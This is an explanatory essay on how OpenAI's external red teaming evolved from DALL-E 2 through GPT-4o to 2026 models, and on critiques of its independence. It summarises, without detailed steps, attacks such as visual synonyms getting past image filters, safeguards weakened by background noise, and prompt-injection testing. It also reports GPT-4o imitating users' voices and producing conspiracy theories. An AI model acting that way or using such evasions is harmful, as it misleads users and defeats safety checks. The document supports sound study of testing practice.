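Paul Röttger, who tested for harmful content, said in *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023) that it was very difficult to predict how people would use these models. An early example was plug-ins, which OpenAI introduced within weeks of the launch to let ChatGPT book and order things through other companies' services. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the red team, worried that plug-ins could take humans "out of the loop" and called for much more robust evaluations first. OpenAI said it had tested plug-ins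 before launching them. Hendrycks's general concern was reasonable, since the chemistry work had already shown how much tools could add to the model's abilities.

Aviv Ovadya, a tester from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought red teaming was too narrow. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, he explained that traditional red teaming is meant to protect the system, while GPT-4 could also damage things outside it, such as public institutions and trust. He proposed "violet teaming", which would use the technology to help defend those institutions, for example with tools that detect fraud or manipulation. He wanted as much of this work as possible done before release.

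Ovadya also doubted that companies should decide alone what to release. He suggested citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public are paid to study an issue and make recommendations. Meta had tried small ones on climate misinformation. An assembly could help decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision OpenAI had kept for itself, though it would probably be worse than a chemist at finding dangerous answers.

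## How the process changed, and what outside researchers say about it

OpenAI used more outside testers for GPT-4 than for DALL-E 2, and more again for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles speech as well as text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the third exercise.

| | DALL-E 2 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 23 | More than 50 | More than 100 |
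| Time from recruitment to first release | About two months | About seven months | No recruitment date in the card; testing began about two months before release |
| Fields | Disinformation, bias, violence and harmful imagery around children, among others | 13 main fields | 26 fields of expertise, as described by the testers |
| Versions tested | No details in the 2024 white paper | GPT-4-early, then versions with some mitigations | Early versions through to final candidates |
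| What OpenAI published | Risk document with sample images | System card with selected prompts and answers | System card with the size of each phase and some before-and-after scores |

The larger team did not get more time to test before release. GPT-4o's testers worked from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI released the model in May. That first release produced only text, and the testers focused mainly on speech, so the short lead time matters less than it would have for GPT-4.

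The group was also more international. Its members came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, whereas GPT-4's testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Most of the languages probably had only a few speakers in the group, though, and the card doesn't show how much testing each received.

For GPT-4o, Ahmad no longer had the title of lead. OpenAI lists Troy Peterson as "Red-teaming lead" and Ahmad among the core contributors on preparedness, safety and policy. She also contributed to the system card.

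### Four phases for GPT-4o

Ten people first tested early versions that accepted speech or text and gave a single reply. Thirty then tested versions with early safety mitigations, which also accepted images and could hold longer conversations. Sixty-five tested the next set, and 65 tested the final candidates through the iPhone app, as a customer would use them. The four phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one.

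The last phase filled a gap in the GPT-4 exercise, for which OpenAI listed only pre-launch versions among those the outside experts used. Testing the finished product matters because some safeguards are separate from the model, and testers who have access only to the model can't try to get past them.

In rare cases, GPT-4o unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a problem that would have been hard to predict from text models. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and added a program that ends the conversation if the output doesn't match them. The program caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests, but OpenAI acknowledged that it might also cut off harmless conversations in languages other than English.

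OpenAI also published scores for GPT-4o before and after its safety work, which are more useful than GPT-4's headline comparison with GPT-3.5 because they track a single model. When asked to identify a speaker by voice, GPT-4o correctly refused 83% of the time at first and 98% at deployment. When asked to infer personal traits from a voice, it went from 60% correct responses to 84%, so about one in six was still wrong. The scores show which problems shrank, but the red team's contribution still can't be separated from the rest of the training.

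Some problems were only partly fixed at release. Background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to weaken the model's safeguards. Testers could also get it to speak false information and conspiracy theories, and they worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive.

### The method in the white paper

Ahmad, Sandhini Agarwal, Michael Lampe and Pamela Mishkin described OpenAI's general method in a white paper dated 21 November 2024. They posted it to a public research archive in January 2025.

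Ahmad and her colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming. It can uncover new risks, as it did with GPT-4o's imitation of voices. It can test safeguards, such as DALL-E's defences against sexual content, which visual synonyms got past. It brings in expertise that OpenAI's staff lack. For example, scientists assessed whether the o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. It also provides an independent view of the risks.

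Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against visual synonyms before deployment, but early versions of DALL-E 3 were vulnerable again, so testers need to check for old failures as well as new ones.

A red teaming campaign, in their account, has four steps:

1. **Choose the testers.** OpenAI's staff decide which risks to prioritise and what kinds of people could investigate them.
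2. **Choose the versions.** The company decides how finished a model the testers will see and which safeguards it will have.
3. **Prepare the testers.** They get a way to use the model, instructions, and guidance on recording their results.
4. **Use the results.** Staff sort the findings, compare them with company policy and turn some of them into repeatable tests.

For the first step, the paper recommends starting from a specific question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" This pointed to science, cybersecurity and a model acting on its own for GPT-4, and to misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

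Testers usually record the prompt, the response, the type of problem, its severity and how they judged it. Instructions can be open-ended when the aim is to find new risks, or they can list specific threats to test. Some of this would have helped with Labenz's complaint that the GPT-4 team had too little direction, although a written procedure doesn't prove that every later tester got good guidance.

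Choosing which version of a model to test involves a trade-off. Testing an early model without safeguards can reveal what the system can do while there is still time to change it. But an early model may be awkward to use and less capable than the final one, and further training may remove the failures testers find. Testing a late version better shows what customers will encounter, but leaves less time for fixes. Testing the released product includes every safeguard, but by then the public is already exposed to any problems testers find.

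Giving testers several versions of a model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, is sensible if the company can afford it, but it works only if the late rounds can still affect the release. Otherwise the final testers can document a serious problem but have little chance of preventing it.

### How DALL-E 3 testers' prompts became a test

DALL-E 3 is an example of the fourth step. Red teamers found gaps in the system involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then used their prompts as examples and had GPT-4 write many more.

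When people used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, a language model first rewrote their request. OpenAI built an automated evaluation, with GPT-4 as the classifier, to check whether that model refused forbidden requests or changed them enough to make them acceptable.

The white paper's account doesn't quite match the DALL·E 3 card, where OpenAI named data from early users and synthetic prompts from GPT-4 as its two main sources of evaluation prompts. The accounts are compatible if GPT-4 based some of its prompts on the red teamers' work, but OpenAI doesn't say so in the card.

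The card also shows how a good score on such a test can mislead. OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 with 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for pictures of public figures. An early version produced public figures in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version in none. But when the company gave the launch version 500 difficult prompts from early users, about 0.7% still produced a public figure.

Results for a filter meant to catch sexual images support the same conclusion. OpenAI scored it on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The first version scored 98.4 on a set labelled as red team data but only 63.7 on data from early users, so the early-user data showed much more room for improvement. Later changes raised the score on early-user data to 85.1 and barely changed the score on red team data.

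That supports the argument Miles Brundage made during the DALL-E 2 preview that a limited release reveals problems researchers miss. Red teaming is still useful, since early users may have no reason to try the most dangerous requests and shouldn't have to discover them by accident.

Red teaming can also prompt research into a new ability. Testers found that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could recover text that another had encoded or compressed.

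### Vague aims and chosen testers

The most developed academic criticism comes from Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they examined six exercises, including GPT-4's, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or how to judge whether it had succeeded.

They take a position between the two options in their subtitle, "silver bullet or security theater". They think red teaming is valuable, and found that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They call it theatre when people present it as an answer to every possible risk.

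Feffer and colleagues want organisers to specify the threat, the acceptable level of risk and the criteria for success before testing begins, because vague aims make it easy to declare success. If a company asks 100 people to look for problems and they find 50, the testing could have been thorough, the model could have been poor, or the testers could have spent their time on the easiest failures.

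Ahmad and colleagues partly answer this objection with their opening questions and standard records, which would make it clearer what a campaign covered. But they don't propose a general measure of success, and a completely fixed plan would be a mistake when the aim is to find risks nobody has thought of.

The white paper does less to address the developer's control over selection. Ahmad and colleagues defend letting staff set the first priorities because they know the model and its earlier results. Outside experts can then broaden the list. This is practical, but the company still chooses the experts who might challenge its priorities.

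Seven of the 16 people whom OpenAI thanked for testing DALL-E 3 also appear in its list of GPT-4o testers. Experienced testers are useful, and returning doesn't make them less honest, but anyone who hopes to be invited again has a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI. Letting an outside body choose some of the testers would reduce that pressure while keeping experienced people involved.

Feffer and colleagues also found no common standard for reporting results. They want companies to publish, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what fixes followed and what other tests the company ran. The GPT-4o card covers fixes and other tests fairly well. It covers resources only partly, giving the number of testers and the dates but not the testers' hours or pay. For GPT-4, the hours and pay became public only when testers spoke to the Financial Times (2023).

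### Old results and no duty to act

Red teaming results can become outdated quickly because companies keep changing their models and products. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend turning findings into evaluations that companies can rerun. But companies would still need people to look for new kinds of failure after major changes.

A harder problem is that the developer can ignore the findings. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to a decision not to release the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they relied on public reports, and a company has little reason to publish one about a model it abandoned. Their explanation is still convincing. Employees may have conflicts of interest that stop them from recommending a delay, and outsiders who recommend one have no power to impose it.

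Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe how such pressure can work. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Testing often began only after developers had built the product, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. On another project, managers ordered testers to stop after their attacks interrupted a weather prediction system.

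Other participants described testing as a compliance exercise. One expert worked from a government-approved list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and checked whether a chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, so that regulators would look elsewhere.

These interviews are not evidence about OpenAI, and the sample was small, came from one country and consisted mostly of people inside organisations. But any company with a launch date would have an incentive to dismiss a late and expensive finding. OpenAI's use of outsiders and early versions should help, although neither gives a tester the power to delay a launch.

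Ren and colleagues also found that most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who had to look at disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues list harm to testers among the limits of red teaming and recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. They are also concerned about the cost of the work, the danger of revealing attack methods, and the advantage early access may give testers in their own research or business.

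The paper's most important concession, near its end, is that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". An external threshold would provide the missing pass mark, so the company could no longer wait until it had seen the results to decide how much risk was acceptable, and accountability would address the lack of a duty to act. Neither would ensure that the testers were independent or had looked in the right places.

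In their concession, Ahmad and colleagues don't say who should set the thresholds or what should happen when a model fails. OpenAI's announcement of the paper omits the concession but repeats the call beside it for more public input on how models should behave. It also lists three limits of red teaming but leaves out cost, harm to testers and unfair advantage. Ahmad and colleagues cite the Carnegie Mellon paper and thank Feffer for his advice, so they evidently knew the criticism well.

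By then, OpenAI had thresholds of its own under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules on catastrophic risks. It said in the GPT-4o card that it would not deploy a model above the "high" threshold until mitigations had lowered the score to medium. It rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall because of the model's ability to persuade people. This standard was clearer than at the GPT-4 launch, when OpenAI published no pass mark, but the company still set it and judged its own product against it.

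### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Government testers have since provided more independent scrutiny. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for users, and later red teamed the released version and found new vulnerabilities. A government body has its own staff and doesn't depend on a company for its next assignment, though CAISI still depended on OpenAI for early access.

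Image testing has changed greatly since DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not describe an external red team. Its main results come from an automated evaluation using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, the system generated 3,112 images. An AI grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules, and safeguards caught all but 27 of those.

Twenty-three people could not have checked thousands of images so consistently each time OpenAI changed the system. But the evaluation counts only violations that the grader detects, and the card has no results on demographic bias, which was a central concern of the DALL-E 2 testers.

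Human judgement still changed the outcome in one area, biological risk. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review images that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and the expert found a few of them accurate enough to be useful. In response, the company applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability. OpenAI doesn't say whether the expert was an employee or an outsider.

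OpenAI still uses outside testers for its language models. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, an outside company, to test whether malicious instructions in material the model reads could misdirect it. The overview doesn't give the number of outside testers or their hours, so it doesn't show whether their share of the testing has grown or shrunk.

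Automated red teaming now does more of the search for failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's system found more successful attacks than human red teamers did. People are still needed to decide which failures matter, but that is getting harder too. Ahmad and colleagues had warned that testers would need more expertise as models improved, and Astra can find previously unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

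Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. Those protections may well have justified the release, but OpenAI had both set the threshold and decided which protections were enough.
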